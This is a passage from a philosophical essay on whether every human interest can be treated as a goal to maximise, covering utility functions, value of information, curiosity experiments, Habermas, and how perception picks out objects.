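Some commitments don't seem to aim at producing a result. K. L. Sylvan's *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* gives the example of someone who intends to respect another person's privacy and therefore knocks before entering the room. Knocking is what respecting his privacy amounts to at that moment, and she doesn't regard it as a means of producing respect for privacy.

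Whether people treat privacy as a goal or as a limit on their own conduct affects what they do when one intrusion would prevent more by others. Suppose a woman could stop two other people from each reading one of her housemate's letters by reading one herself. She would read it if her goal were to minimise intrusion, but not if she regarded his privacy as a limit on her own conduct.

Philosophers such as James Dreier and Douglas Portmore reply that a utility function can include the limit. Let each letter that someone else reads count as −1, and each letter that she reads count as −100. Leaving the letter alone scores −2 and reading it scores −100. But suppose she knows that unless she reads one letter today, she will give in to temptation and read two tomorrow. Reading one now scores −100 and refusing scores −200, so she maximises the function by reading one. To avoid this, the function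 must penalise only what she does now, so she needs a new function tomorrow.

An absolute limit is harder to include. If she would not read the letter whatever was at stake, no finite penalty is large enough, and an infinite penalty violates the continuity axiom. Some theorists would replace the single number with a list of numbers and compare lists the way a dictionary orders words, so that no amount of convenience could outweigh an intrusion. That could match her behaviour, but it gives up the continuity axiom and therefore the theorem that depends on it.

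A function that gives the highest value to honest testimony will correctly predict what the witness at the fixed trial does, but it won't capture her reason, because she isn't trying to add one more true statement to the world. Amartya Sen suggested describing each person with three rankings, one for narrow self-interest, one for self-interest that includes sympathy with others, and one for commitments that may go against both. A single ranking that merged all three could still predict the witness's choice, but it wouldn't show that she made it out of commitment.

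Piper makes a harsher criticism. Her character Dick wants to become honest and compassionate, so he goes to therapy and asks his colleagues to confront him about his behaviour. When they accuse him in a meeting of dismissing women's suggestions, he feels insulted and wants to storm out, but he stays because he is committed to improving himself. Piper thinks many of us would doubt his sincerity. On the model she is attacking, compassion and a sense of duty are only tools for satisfying desires, and matter less than those desires. Her criticism is fair if the only final end is getting what one wants. But a utility function could give a high value to outcomes in which Dick's colleagues are treated fairly, whether or not he finds this satisfying.

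### Ends that are vague and take time

Sergio Tenenbaum doubts that even choosing means well is a matter of maximising. Summarising his book *Rational Powers in Action* in the journal Philosophical Inquiries (2023), he argues that most human ends are vague and take time to pursue. Suppose a man baking a cake stops to listen to the radio. His end doesn't settle exactly how good the cake must be or when it must be ready. Another millisecond of radio will make no difference to the cake, so at every moment he prefers to go on listening. If he always acts on that preference, he will never finish the cake.

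Tenenbaum thinks there is no exact last moment at which the man should stop. He could stop at many moments, having heard a decent amount of radio and still able to make a decent cake. At each of them, he may rationally stop even though he prefers more radio, and rationality requires him to stop at some point before it is too late. He can therefore be irrational over the whole afternoon without being irrational at any moment in it. Herbert Simon recommended settling for good enough because people can't calculate what is best. Tenenbaum thinks even an agent with unlimited powers of calculation would have to do so, because there is no best combination of cake and radio.

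Tenenbaum uses a puzzle from the philosopher Warren Quinn to argue that there need not be a best moment to stop, even one that nobody could identify. A woman wears a device that gives her electric shocks. She receives $100,000 for each setting she moves up, but she can never move down. She can barely notice the difference between one setting and the next, so each offer looks good, but at the highest settings she would gladly return all the money to be rid of the pain. Her preferences break the transitivity axiom, and unlike Jane, she can't repair them by adding new ones.

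A maximiser has to say that there is a last setting at which stopping is rational, say 400. Tenenbaum then imagines another person whose back already hurts as much as setting 400. A company offers her a single payment of $100,000 to test a cosmetic that will raise her pain to the level of setting 401. Accepting seems perfectly reasonable, yet anyone who thinks it irrational to go past 400 must also think it irrational to accept. In Tenenbaum's view, taking the single payment doesn't threaten the end of living a fairly painless life, whereas taking the series of payments does. A determined maximiser could insist that there is one point at which $100,000 is too little for a barely noticeable increase in pain. That is consistent, but it assumes that people's concern about pain is more precise than it seems to be.

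Tenenbaum also uses Hume's tolerance of people's ends to argue against the maximisers. If a theory of instrumental rationality must accept whatever ends people have, it must accept vague ones. Someone who loves novels and wants to do her job properly may have no view about whether reading 3,182 novels is better than reading 3,181 and doing slightly more at work.

Preferences still have a place in Tenenbaum's theory. A person who wants a house has reason to prefer bricks to straw, and if a hiker's only ends are quiet, beauty and exercise, a hike that is better in all three respects is the better choice. The mathematics of expected utility is most useful for general-purpose means such as money, where more is usually better. Brunero, in *The extended theory of instrumental rationality and means-ends coherence*, objects that Tenenbaum's focus on actions makes the theory too narrow, since people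 can be instrumentally irrational about something they intend to do but haven't started. Tenenbaum may need to amend the theory to meet this objection, but the objection doesn't support maximising.

If he is right, people can still state their interests as ends, but many of those ends are not quantities. The birdwatcher may want to know her local birds well. She can always learn another song, and no single extra song would spoil her other ends, but she can still learn too few or too many.

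### Whether means-ends coherence is a norm at all

In 2005, the philosopher Joseph Raz argued that instrumental rationality is a myth, although it seems to be what Broome's man lacks when he sits singing in the burning hotel. On views like Raz's, the man has good reason to live, which gives him good reason to climb out of the window. His mistake is to ignore that reason, so we don't need an extra rule that people should match their means to their ends. Niko Kolodny went further and asked whether people have any reason to keep their attitudes coherent.

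A poisoner is a better test case than the man in the hotel, because the poisoner has no good reason to pursue his end. He intends to kill his uncle tonight and knows that he needs arsenic, but he doesn't bother to get any. He has no duty to buy it, yet something still seems wrong with his thinking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality*, Stephen Darwall explains cases like this by a separate requirement of coherence, which implies nothing about what anyone has reason to do.

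Sylvan accepts that rational thought has a structure of this kind but denies that the structure consists of means and ends. Someone who builds a toy house for fun lays each block as part of building it, not as a means to having built it. Buying the blocks beforehand is a precondition for building it. Sylvan thinks that counting parts as means hides an important difference. Eating each bite of a sandwich as a means to finishing it is very different from eating each bite as part of enjoying it.

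Sylvan thinks that people who treat their own actions as mere means are alienated from what they do and not fully rational. Factory workers who see no value in their work and do it only for the wages are an example. Sylvan would therefore replace "in order to" with the broader "for the sake of". Someone can go to the fridge for the sake of getting milk, but also act for the sake of equality or of a friend, and a friend is not a state of affairs that she brings about.

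Part of this depends on a narrow use of the word "means", since most people would call buying the blocks a means to building the house. The argument from alienation also seems too strong. A mother who works a tedious shift to feed her children may hate every minute without being irrational. Sylvan could rightly say that she works for her children's sake, which gives the shift its meaning, but she still chose the shift for the money.

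Whether every human interest can be written as a goal to maximise doesn't depend on whether coherence is a separate norm, but the value of a complete list of someone's goals does. If Raz is right, the list would give her reason to take the means only to the goals worth pursuing, and she can't identify those through skill with means.

### Recording an interest and explaining it

The number 0.7 means that the birdwatcher would exchange an exhibition for a particular gamble. We can't tell from it what she sees in the paintings. Her neighbour might also give the exhibition 0.7 because he likes the museum's café. We could tell them apart by asking how much each would enjoy the exhibition with the café closed, but we would only think to ask that if we already had some idea of why people go to exhibitions.

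Decision theorists can accept this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes the theory as a minimal account of rationality that sets aside the question of which desires are appropriate. Piper thinks the theory loses a lot by leaving this question out. She mentions a man who lies unwashed in a hotel room, living on codeine and old films while his employees run his business empire. Under the model, this is not irrational if it is what he ultimately wants. An argument that he should want something else makes no sense under the model either, because only a desire he already has can justify an action.

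A utility function also can't explain how people come to care about new things. Before the birdwatcher listened to a warbler, telling one from another had no value in her utility function. Maximising it could have led her to walk in the woods for the exercise, or for the company of a friend who knew the songs. Once the friend had pointed out the difference between two songs, she wanted to know which bird was singing, and she couldn't have worked out from her old utilities that she should start wanting that.

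## Whether wanting to know is only a means to other ends

Most knowledge is useful for something. For example, a walker who knows when the tide turns can cross the sands safely. If all knowledge were useful in this way, nobody would need to count knowing among her final ends, because her other ends would already give her reason to want it.

Epistemic instrumentalism applies this thought to the norms of belief. It holds that people should believe what their evidence supports because doing so helps them reach their goals. In some versions the goal is cognitive, usually to have true beliefs and avoid false ones, and in others any goal will do. *Evidential Support and Instrumental Rationality* (Brössel, Eder and Huber 2014) quotes the philosopher W. V. Quine, who called the study of what people ought to believe "a branch of engineering". Like engineering, that study would explain how to reach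 a goal without claiming that anyone must have it.

The view appeals to philosophers who want to explain what people ought to believe in terms of ordinary facts about means and ends. It would also explain reasons for belief and reasons for action in the same way. Müller and Díaz, in *Normativity in cases of Epistemic Indifference*, call its opponents intrinsicalists. Intrinsicalists think it is a basic fact that people ought to believe what the evidence supports, regardless of what they want.

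### Kelly's objection

Thomas Kelly argued in 2003 that evidence can give people reason to believe things they have no wish to know. Suppose you plan to see a film and are avoiding the reviews so you don't learn the ending. A stranger on the bus announces that the detective did it. You now have good reason to believe this, although believing it serves none of your goals and frustrates one of them.

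An instrumentalist could answer that you do want the truth about the film but want the surprise more. Brössel and colleagues suggest that you are trying to learn the ending in a particularly entertaining way. But Kelly also gave examples of questions he didn't care about at all, such as whether Bertrand Russell was left-handed. If he came across strong evidence that Russell was left-handed, he would have the same reasons to believe it as someone who had set out to discover it.

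Some philosophers reply to Kelly by looking for a goal he overlooked. Mark Schroeder points out that beliefs are connected, so a mistake about the number of Jupiter's moons might lead to others and eventually prevent Mary from buying the shoes she wants. This is possible, but the risk is tiny, and the evidence about Jupiter seems no weaker for someone who doesn't want to buy anything. Hilary Kornblith argues that whatever people want, they need true beliefs to compare the costs and benefits of their options. That is a good reason to have a general habit of following the evidence, but it is less clear why it should apply to a fact that everyone knows is useless.

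Michelle Dyke appeals to the aims of the groups people belong to. A community that wants to be well informed will have standards of evidence, and its members have reason to follow them even when they don't care about the answer. Christopher Cowie and Asbjørn Steglich-Petersen appeal instead to aims a person ought to have. Someone with a chemical kit for repairing his lawn may have good practical reasons to find out whether it harms the environment, and therefore reason to believe the evidence that it does, even if he would rather not think about it. Steglich-Petersen accepts that when there is no reason to find out, the evidence permits a belief but doesn't require it.

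Kelly argues that even if belief by its nature aims at truth, forming a belief doesn't give a person that aim. According to a Harvard course handout, *Against Epistemic Teleology, Pt. 1* (2011), he compares this to hearts, which have the aim of pumping blood, though having a heart doesn't give anyone that goal.

Müller and Díaz put cases like Kelly's to people without philosophical training. In one, Nancy has no desire to know the official drink of Delaware, but a reliable friend grabs her by the shoulders and tells her that it is milk. Participants generally agreed with Kelly that people in such cases ought to believe what they have learned, but many found it hard to accept that believing it would serve no aim at all. Their judgements fitted best with replies like Cowie's, which appeal to aims a person ought to have. This supports the instrumentalists a little, but the method looks for correlations,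 so participants may have decided first that Nancy should believe her friend and then credited her with an aim to match.

### What the evidence supports and what to believe

In a 2007 reply to Kelly, Adam Leite distinguished what a person's evidence supports from what she ought to believe. We all have strong evidence for countless propositions that are not worth forming an opinion about, and nobody is irrational for ignoring them. The evidence becomes a reason to believe only when believing would serve one of the person's goals.

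Kelly replied in *Evidence and Normativity* (2007) that if Leite were right, it shouldn't sound odd to say that you have overwhelming evidence for something but no reason to think it true. Yet it sounds very odd. *Against Evidential Minimalism* gives Leite some support, arguing that a person can have strong evidence for something and fail to believe it without being open to criticism. But Leite's best examples are of people who form no opinion, so they don't help much with someone who considers the evidence about Russell and then believes the opposite of what it supports.

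Brössel and colleagues try to keep what is right on both sides. They compare evidence to a financial reason for buying a lottery ticket. Such a reason exists whenever buying the ticket maximises a person's expected gain, but it becomes a reason for her to act on only if she cares about money. In the same way, evidence gives a reason to believe something if one wants the truth about it. Kelly's sentence sounds odd because people normally assume that everyone in a conversation wants the truth, though this isn't always so. A man who loves his wife may have strong evidence that she is unfaithful and know that he will be happier believing otherwise. Believing in her fidelity would then be rational given his actual goals, but irrational given the goal of truth.

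This explains why the force of evidence doesn't vary with what people want. But it measures beliefs against a goal that the believer may not have, and one could measure them against any other goal in the same way. The husband's actual ends don't make the standard of truth apply to him. Another difficulty, raised in the handout, is that the usual requirement of means-ends coherence concerns intentions. It could require the birdwatcher to intend to raise her binoculars, but not to believe that the bird is a chiffchaff.

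Cowie's *In defence of instrumentalism about epistemic normativity* (2014) makes a more positive case, which he calls the Argument from Coincidence. Following the evidence is useful in practice, and people also have reasons to follow it. If the usefulness doesn't explain the reasons, it is an embarrassing coincidence that the two go together. An opponent might answer that evidence points to the truth and that truth is generally useful, so there is no coincidence. Cowie would presumably ask why people should have reason to believe the truth, and the intrinsicalist has to say that they just do.

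Intrinsicalists need not claim that every truth is worth having. Stephen Grimm gives the example of someone who idly and carelessly counts the specks of dust on his desk and concludes that there are eighteen. If only truths on interesting subjects have value for their own sake, it is hard to explain why we criticise his careless belief. But if all truths have such value, so does an accurate count of the dust, which Grimm finds deeply implausible. He proposes that we have a duty to keep our beliefs in good order because other people might one day need what we know. The handout's objection is that, by the same reasoning, nobody should crumple a piece of paper in case someone else needs a smooth one.

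Grimm's example suggests that the standards for belief apply even to things we have no wish to know. Someone can form a careless belief about dust without missing anything worth knowing. Kelly's cases all begin with someone who already has the evidence, so they don't explain why anyone would look for it.

### The value of free information

The best argument that a means-ends reasoner will seek information comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who proved in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected utility of a decision. Suppose an agent can choose between a bet that pays 10 or 0 units of utility with equal probability and a safe option that pays 6.

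Without looking: the bet is worth (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × 0) = 5, so the agent takes the safe 6.

With free, perfect information: (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × 6) = 8, because the agent bets only when the bet will win.

If looking costs 3: 8 − 3 = 5, so the agent doesn't look and takes the safe 6.

The information is worth 2, the difference between 8 and 6, and the agent will pay anything up to that amount. To see why free information can't do harm, consider what the agent could do after looking. It could still bet whatever it saw, for an expected 5, or still play safe whatever it saw, for 6. Looking adds a new plan, which is to bet after good news and play safe after bad. An extra option can't make the best option worse. In symbols, where *e* is a possible result of looking and *a* is an act, Good's theorem says:

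Σ p(e) × max EU(a | e) ≥ max Σ p(e) × EU(a | e)

On the left, the agent chooses the best act for each result separately, while on the right it must choose one act for all of them.

Imperfect information can also be valuable. If a tipster is right 80% of the time, whichever way the bet will go, his recommendation raises the probability of winning to 80%. The bet is then worth 8, so the agent takes it. When he advises against it, the agent takes the safe 6. The two kinds of tip are equally likely, so hearing him is worth (0.5 × 8) + (0.5 × 6) = 7, an improvement of 1. A tipster who is right only 55% of the time is worth nothing, because the bet is worth only 5.5 even when he recommends it, and the agent takes the safe 6 either way. Evidence that couldn't change the decision has no value, however much the agent would learn from it.

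Others had seen this before Good. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds an early version in a 1931 article in which Hosiasson asked why people prefer probabilities based on more data. Frank Ramsey, who died in 1930, had already proved that free knowledge is beneficial in expectation, in a note unpublished for decades, *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (Ramsey, 1990). Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended the proof to evidence that leaves people unsure of what they have seen. For example, a glimpse of pale legs in bad light might make the birdwatcher a little more confident that she is looking at a willow warbler, without making her certain of anything.

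The theorem holds only if looking does not itself make the agent worse off, does not affect the outcome the agent is interested in, and is followed by the right revision of beliefs and the best choice. The first condition fails when learning how a movie ends takes away the suspense. The second fails when a photographer opens her camera to check whether the film has wound on, because opening it ruins the film. The blog post *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls Good's conclusion clearly false if one ignores what the proof presupposes.

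Many people give a lot of weight to the harm that knowing can do. In *Cassandra's Regret*, Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero (2017) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in Germany and Spain and found that 85% to 90% would not want to know about certain bad future events, such as when their partner would die. Refusing to know this doesn't necessarily conflict with Good's theorem, since the knowledge might spoil the years before the death.

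For an agent with no interest in knowledge as such, inquiry is worth only what it adds to later decisions. If the agent has many plans and an uncertain future, it will still want to know about many things, including some that only might be useful. But none of the birdwatcher's decisions depends on whether she is looking at a chiffchaff, so in her place such an agent would see no value in learning the bird's name and would not stand in the cold for five minutes to hear its song.

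### Wanting to know for its own sake

Suppose the agent in the example also wants to know how the bet will turn out, for no further reason, and gives this knowledge a utility of 2. If looking costs 3, it now scores 8 − 3 + 2 = 7, which beats the safe 6. A utility function can therefore include curiosity as a final end, as the representation theorem suggests, but the value of 2 does not come from Good's proof.

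Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, treats the practical value of gathering evidence separately from its epistemic value, which is commonly measured by scoring beliefs for accuracy. If the birdwatcher is 50% confident that the bird is a chiffchaff, her squared error is 0.25 whichever bird it is. Hearing the song and becoming certain of the right answer would reduce it to 0. On this measure, even a tipster who is right 55% of the time has some value, since he reduces the expected squared error from 0.25 to 0.2475, though he was worth nothing to the gambler. Anyone who wants accuracy for its own sake therefore has a reason to listen to him when no bet depends on it, although someone still has to decide how much a given gain in accuracy is worth. The score also gives the same value to a gain in accuracy about birds as to an equal gain about dust.

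Psychologists have tested whether people will pay for information they can't use. In *Intrinsic Valuation of Information in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, Bennett, Bode and colleagues (2016) ran two experiments, with 80 participants in all, in which people could pay to find out early whether they had won a lottery. Knowing early didn't change the odds, and they would learn the result soon anyway, but they were still willing to give up considerable amounts of money to know. In *The Wick in the Candle of Learning*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2009) used trivia questions. Some participants saw 50 questions and had 25 tokens to buy answers, at one token each, while others had to wait for the answers they wanted. People spent more tokens and more time on the questions they had said they were curious about.

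Curiosity can also overcome the fear of pain. *The Pandora Effect* (Hsee and Ruan, 2016) describes an experiment in which 54 students waited in a room with ten trick pens, supposedly left over from another study. Half of the students could see from stickers which five pens would give an electric shock and which were harmless. The other half knew only that each pen might do either. The students who knew what to expect clicked about three pens on average, and those who didn't clicked about five. Knowing which pens were live was useful only for avoiding shocks, and the students could have avoided them by not clicking any pens.

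People sometimes pay for useless information for reasons other than curiosity. Tversky and Shafir (1992), in *The Disjunction Effect in Choice Under Uncertainty*, asked students to imagine that they had just taken a difficult exam and could buy a cheap holiday in Hawaii. Of those told that they had passed, 54% would buy it, as would 57% of those told that they had failed. When the result was still unknown, only 32% would buy it, while 61% would pay a $5 fee to keep the offer open until they heard. Some of them may have wanted the holiday only if they passed, or only if they failed, and for them the $5 was well spent. But many seem to have been willing to pay for news that wouldn't change their decision. Tversky and Shafir attributed this to people wanting a reason for their choice. A student who has passed can take the holiday to celebrate, and one who has failed can take it as consolation,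 but one who doesn't know the result has neither reason yet.

A defender of instrumentalism can also try to explain curiosity as a means to another end. Bennett and colleagues' results fitted a model in which people dislike prolonged uncertainty. Perhaps participants wanted relief, much as Hume thought that people pry into their neighbours' business to escape the discomfort of an unsettled idea. A hypothetical pill that removed the discomfort but left the question unanswered would separate the wish for relief from the wish to know. Someone who wanted only relief would be as happy with the pill as with the answer. The birdwatcher would probably refuse it, because she still wouldn't know the answer. The experiments show that people want information for more than its use in decisions, but none offered participants anything like the pill, so they don't show exactly what people want it for.

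Curiosity may well have evolved because knowledge helped our ancestors survive. That would explain why people want to know things, but it wouldn't make survival their aim. Similarly, people who like sweet food don't eat it to get through a famine.

The wish to understand is different from the wish to be informed. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring countries match. Their proof relied on a computer to check far more cases than a person could follow. Many mathematicians were dissatisfied, partly because they distrusted the computer, but also because the proof gave them good grounds for believing the theorem without showing them why it was true. A more illuminating proof would be no more useful to mapmakers, who had never needed the theorem.

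### Habermas on the interests that guide inquiry

So far, the choice has been between wanting knowledge for its uses and wanting it for its own sake. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas rejected both descriptions in *Knowledge and Human Interests*, published in German in 1968. He thought that the idea of pure theory, free of all interests, was an illusion. But he also thought that controlling things is only one of the interests that inquiry serves, and he described three:

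- The technical interest is in predicting and controlling natural processes. It guides the natural sciences and is rooted in work.
- The practical interest is in reaching an understanding with other people. It guides history and the interpretation of texts, and is rooted in language.
- The emancipatory interest is in freeing people from compulsions and relations of power that they have mistaken for facts of nature. It guides psychoanalysis and the criticism of ideology.

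Habermas used "interest" to mean whatever determines what counts as success in a field, rather than the motives of particular researchers. An astronomer can't control a galaxy and may simply love the sky. But Habermas claimed that the methods of her science, such as measurement and repeatable tests of predictions, produce the sort of knowledge that people could use to control things if they could reach them.

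The technical interest can't replace the other two. Suppose a historian finds a letter in which a seventeenth-century widow forgives a debt. Even if he could predict perfectly which widows forgave debts, he still wouldn't know what she meant by it, or whether she was being generous, pious or sarcastic. To learn that, he has to read the letter as something she said to someone, and revise his assumptions in light of it.

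Inquiry guided by the emancipatory interest can even succeed by making a prediction fail. A man might quarrel with every employer as he once quarrelled with his father. A manager who noticed the pattern could use it to provoke him or keep him quiet, whereas an analyst wants him to recognise it himself so that he can stop repeating it. Habermas argued that an analyst's interpretation is confirmed only when the patient can accept it as the story of his own life. Similarly, a sociologist might find that daughters of miners never apply to university. If the daughters come to see why, the pattern may disappear.

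The main criticism concerns where these interests come from. Habermas called them quasi-transcendental, meaning that they make knowledge possible but have also developed in the natural history of the human species. Thomas McCarthy, in *The Critical Theory of Jürgen Habermas* (1978), objected that this seems circular. We know about the history of our species through the empirical sciences, but according to Habermas the technical interest already shapes what those sciences can find. Biology therefore can't establish the interests if they come before all empirical knowledge.

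Critics also noticed that Habermas used "reflection" for two different activities. One is working out what any speaker or knower must be able to do, as Kant did for the human mind. The other is freeing oneself from a particular self-deception. A linguist who describes the rules of grammar does the first without freeing anyone. Habermas admitted the confusion in a 1973 postscript. The admission did the most damage to his argument for the emancipatory interest, because he had relied on the first kind of reflection to show that the second belongs to reason itself.

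Habermas later gave up trying to base his theory on interests and turned to what people do when they talk. In *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981), he argued that anyone who makes a serious statement claims that it is true, appropriate to make, and sincere. The listener can challenge any of these claims and ask for reasons. Communicative rationality is the ability to settle such challenges by argument. He contrasted it with strategic action, in which a person treats others as parts of the situation and tries to get a result out of them.

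If the birdwatcher tells her friend that the bird is a chiffchaff and he doubts it, she can point to its dark legs or wait with him for the song. She could also get him to say "chiffchaff" by threatening not to drive him home. The threat might work faster, but it wouldn't produce agreement, and neither of them could think it had. A defender of means-ends reasoning can say that her goal was agreement and the threat was a bad way of reaching it. Habermas could accept this, but he would add that she can't specify the goal without mentioning reasons her friend is free to reject. An agent who measured success only by what other people ended up saying would leave those reasons out.

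## Picking out objects in perception as a test case

Before a birdwatcher and her friend can disagree about whether a bird is a chiffchaff, they both have to pick out the same bird from the leaves around it and keep track of it when it hops behind a branch. Picking something out as one distinct object and tracking it as the same object over time is called individuation. People do it so easily that few would mention it if asked what they cared about, which makes it a useful test of whether instrumental rationality covers every human interest.

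An argument from individuation to the displacement claim has four steps:

1. People have an interest in perceiving distinct, lasting objects, even when none of their current goals depends on it.
2. An agent that maximises one goal keeps a distinction only as far as the distinction serves that goal.
3. The agent has limited resources for perceiving and remembering.
4. It will therefore drop or thin out some distinctions that people care about.

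Nobody seems to have published the argument in this form, so it is a reconstruction from several sources. The first step extends the idea of a cognitive interest from knowing facts to seeing things as separate. The second is best supported by the simulations in *The interface theory of perception* (Hoffman, Singh and Prakash), where perception tuned to payoffs beats perception tuned to the truth. The third is true of any agent that could physically exist. If all three steps hold, the conclusion follows for any goal that doesn't need the distinctions in question, so most of the doubt is about the first two.

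### How vision divides a scene into objects

Each cell in the retina responds to the light at one point, so the visual system has to work out which points belong to the same object. Patches that share a colour, lie inside the same edge or move together usually belong to one object. A brown bird on brown bark can be invisible until it moves, because its parts then move together while the bark stays still.

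Xu and Carey (1996), in *Infants' Metaphysics*, divide the rest of the task into two questions: where one object ends and another begins, and whether an object is the same one as before. Neither question has an answer until someone specifies a kind of thing. A pack contains 52 cards, but also four suits and billions of molecules. A caterpillar that turns into a butterfly is still the same animal but no longer the same caterpillar. Philosophers call concepts like *card* and *animal* "sortals", which determine how to count things and when a thing has ceased to exist.

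Xu and Carey suspected that infants begin with one very general sortal, *object*, and learn the others later. In their first experiment, 10-month-olds watched a stage with two screens and a gap between them. A toy came out from behind the left screen and went back, then an identical toy did the same on the right. Nothing crossed the gap. An adult would conclude that there were two toys, because one could not have crossed the gap unseen. The experimenter then turned the screens aside to reveal either one toy or two. The twelve infants who saw this looked at a single toy for 9.3 seconds on average and at two toys for 7.5. They had shown no preference for single toys in earlier trials, when nothing had come out from behind the screens. The infants apparently expected two toys for the same reason an adult would.

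The second experiment used one wide screen. A toy duck came out on one side and went back, and then a white foam ball came out on the other. Adults again infer two objects, this time because ducks don't turn into balls. The 10-month-olds gave no sign of inferring this. They looked at two toys for 10.3 seconds and at one for 7.3, much like infants who had seen nothing come out (11.7 and 8.3). They overcame this preference for two toys if the experimenter first showed them both toys side by side. By 12 months, infants could also use the difference between the toys to infer two objects.

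Psychologists disagree about why the younger infants failed. Wilcox and Baillargeon (1998), in *Object Individuation in Infancy*, tested the idea that infants can use the toys' appearance but have trouble comparing what they saw while the screen was there with what they see once it has gone. Even so, noticing a difference and counting two things seem to be separate abilities. Lin et al. (2024) point out that infants who already treat a feature as important in a certain kind of event may still fail to individuate objects by it. For example, they may notice if a tall object goes behind a screen and a short one comes out, without concluding that there are two objects.

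Adults can keep track of several objects at once even when only their past distinguishes them from other objects. Pylyshyn and Storm (1988), in *Tracking multiple independent targets*, showed seven students a screen with ten identical crosses. One to five of the crosses flashed for ten seconds to mark them as targets. All ten then moved about at random while the students kept their eyes on a square in the middle. When a cross briefly turned into a solid square, the students had to press a key if it was a target. With five targets, they got this right 85.6% of the time. Individual students missed 0% to 8% of these changes when tracking one target, and 6% to 28% when tracking five.

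The targets looked exactly like the other crosses, so the students could pick them out only by following each one from the place where it had flashed. In a second experiment, Pylyshyn and Storm estimated that someone who checked the targets one after another would be right about 40% of the time at best, but their subjects scored 87%. They proposed that the visual system has a few pointers that stick to things and follow them before the viewer has recognised what they are. Not everyone accepts this proposal, and Ayare and Srivastava (2024) try to explain tracking without pointers in *Multiple Object Tracking Without Pre-attentive Indexing*.

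Tracking objects requires attention, which is limited. Alvarez and Franconeri (2007), in *How many objects can you track*, found that people could follow up to eight slow-moving objects, but only one at high enough speeds. Pylyshyn's *Some puzzling findings in multiple object tracking* reports that people who have tracked a set of targets successfully are poor at recalling which target was which. Human vision therefore drops distinctions too, even without a single goal to maximise.

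### A means, a precondition or an interest

Suppose a man wants the blue cup on a crowded draining board. Telling it apart from the bowl behind it is a means to lifting it. But he had to tell it apart from other things before he could want that particular cup, so doing this is also a precondition of having the goal. If his grandmother used to drink from it, he may also care that it is the same cup, and would then feel cheated if someone swapped it for a perfect copy that held tea just as well. In that case, keeping track of the cup is an interest of its own.

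Pylyshyn and Storm make a point about perception similar to the second one. We have to pick out two things before we can see that one is inside or above the other. The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith went much further in *On the Origin of Objects* (1996). He denied that the world is already divided into objects before anyone notices them. He argued that someone has to take a stretch of the world as one thing, which he called registration.

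A sunflower turns to follow the sun, but it responds only to the light that reaches it, so it loses the sun when a building gets in the way. Smith imagined a "super-sunflower" that would keep turning at the right speed while the sun was hidden, and so be facing the right way when it came out again. Smith thought that registering an object begins with this ability to keep in step with something after losing contact with it. The 10-month-olds who looked longer at the single toy had managed this and, unlike a flower, they could also be surprised.

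Smith thought that the way people divide up the world depends partly on what they are doing and partly on the world itself, so they can get it wrong. A farmer, a geologist and a walker might divide the same hillside into fields, layers of rock and footpaths, and each could be mistaken about where a boundary runs.

If Smith is right, that counts against the reduction claim that intelligence is nothing more than instrumental rationality. Instrumental reasoning begins with an end, and most human ends are about particular people and things. The man can't have picked out the cup as a means to getting it, because he didn't have that end until he had picked it out. So if picking out objects is part of intelligence, intelligence includes something besides choosing means.

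Decision theory also begins after objects have been picked out. In a commentary in *Mind, rationality, and cognition* (Chater, Felin and colleagues, 2017), a debate about rationality and perception, the psychologists Nick Chater and Mike Oaksford point out that economists' explanations of choice start from an agent's beliefs and preferences. But someone who prefers coffee to tea and tea to milk must already treat coffee, tea and milk as three different things.

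A defender of the reduction claim could say that the man picked out the cup to serve an earlier end, since he was already looking for something to drink from. That end came from thirst, which a baby can feel before it has picked out anything. This may well be how some individuation starts. This explanation fits the infants in the experiments less well, because they were neither thirsty nor trying to get the toys. As with curiosity, the evolutionary origin of the ability to pick out objects would give the ability a function without giving the infants a goal. Chater and Oaksford describe functions as standards a theorist can define from outside the system. They also concede that in many aspects of perception the system is not optimising any meaningful objective goal.

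Another defence is that individuation isn't part of intelligence but prepares the material for reasoning, much as the lens of the eye does. Pylyshyn and Storm's pointers, which work before the viewer recognises anything, might seem to support this. But the defence is awkward for anyone who measures intelligence as Legg and Hutter do, because their measure doesn't distinguish finding the coins in a camera image from reasoning about them.

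Individuation is a precondition of having goals about objects, but some possible goals are not about objects. AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, seeks only reward, and nothing in its definition requires the programs it uses for prediction to represent an object such as a coin. Because people do have goals about objects, the argument from preconditions is still a problem for the reduction claim as an account of human intelligence. It doesn't show that every intelligent agent must pick things out as people do.

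It also doesn't support the displacement claim. An agent that must pick out cups before it can want them has every reason to keep picking them out. Bostrom's sand-counting machine has to distinguish one grain from the next to keep count. The distinctions at risk are those that a goal neither presupposes nor uses, and losing them matters only if people have some other interest in them.

### Perception tuned to payoffs

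Hoffman's group has used simulated evolution to study what happens to such distinctions. *Natural selection and veridical perceptions* (Mark, Marion and Hoffman, 2010) describes games in which two agents compete for three territories that contain different amounts of food. "Truth" sees exactly how much food each territory has. "Simple" sees a territory as green if the amount is above some threshold and red if it isn't. It picks a green territory at random if there is one, and otherwise a red one. Seeing less takes less energy and less time, so Simple usually chooses first.

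The simplest version shows that Simple gives up little. Suppose each territory holds between 1 and 100 units of food, with every amount equally likely. Mark and colleagues prove that the best threshold is the maximum divided by √3, or about 58. The probability that all three territories are red is then 0.58³, or about 0.195. A red territory contains 29.5 units on average and a green one 79.5.

Simple, choosing first: (0.195 × 29.5) + (0.805 × 79.5) ≈ 69.7

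Exact sight, choosing first: ≈ 75.5

Choosing blindly: 50.5

One red-or-green signal per territory provides most of the benefit of perfect sight. If seeing the exact amounts uses more than about six units' worth of energy, the agent with cruder vision does better even without the advantage of choosing first. The energy needed for sight therefore favours an agent that draws fewer distinctions, but the distinctions it draws are still accurate, since green always means more food than red.

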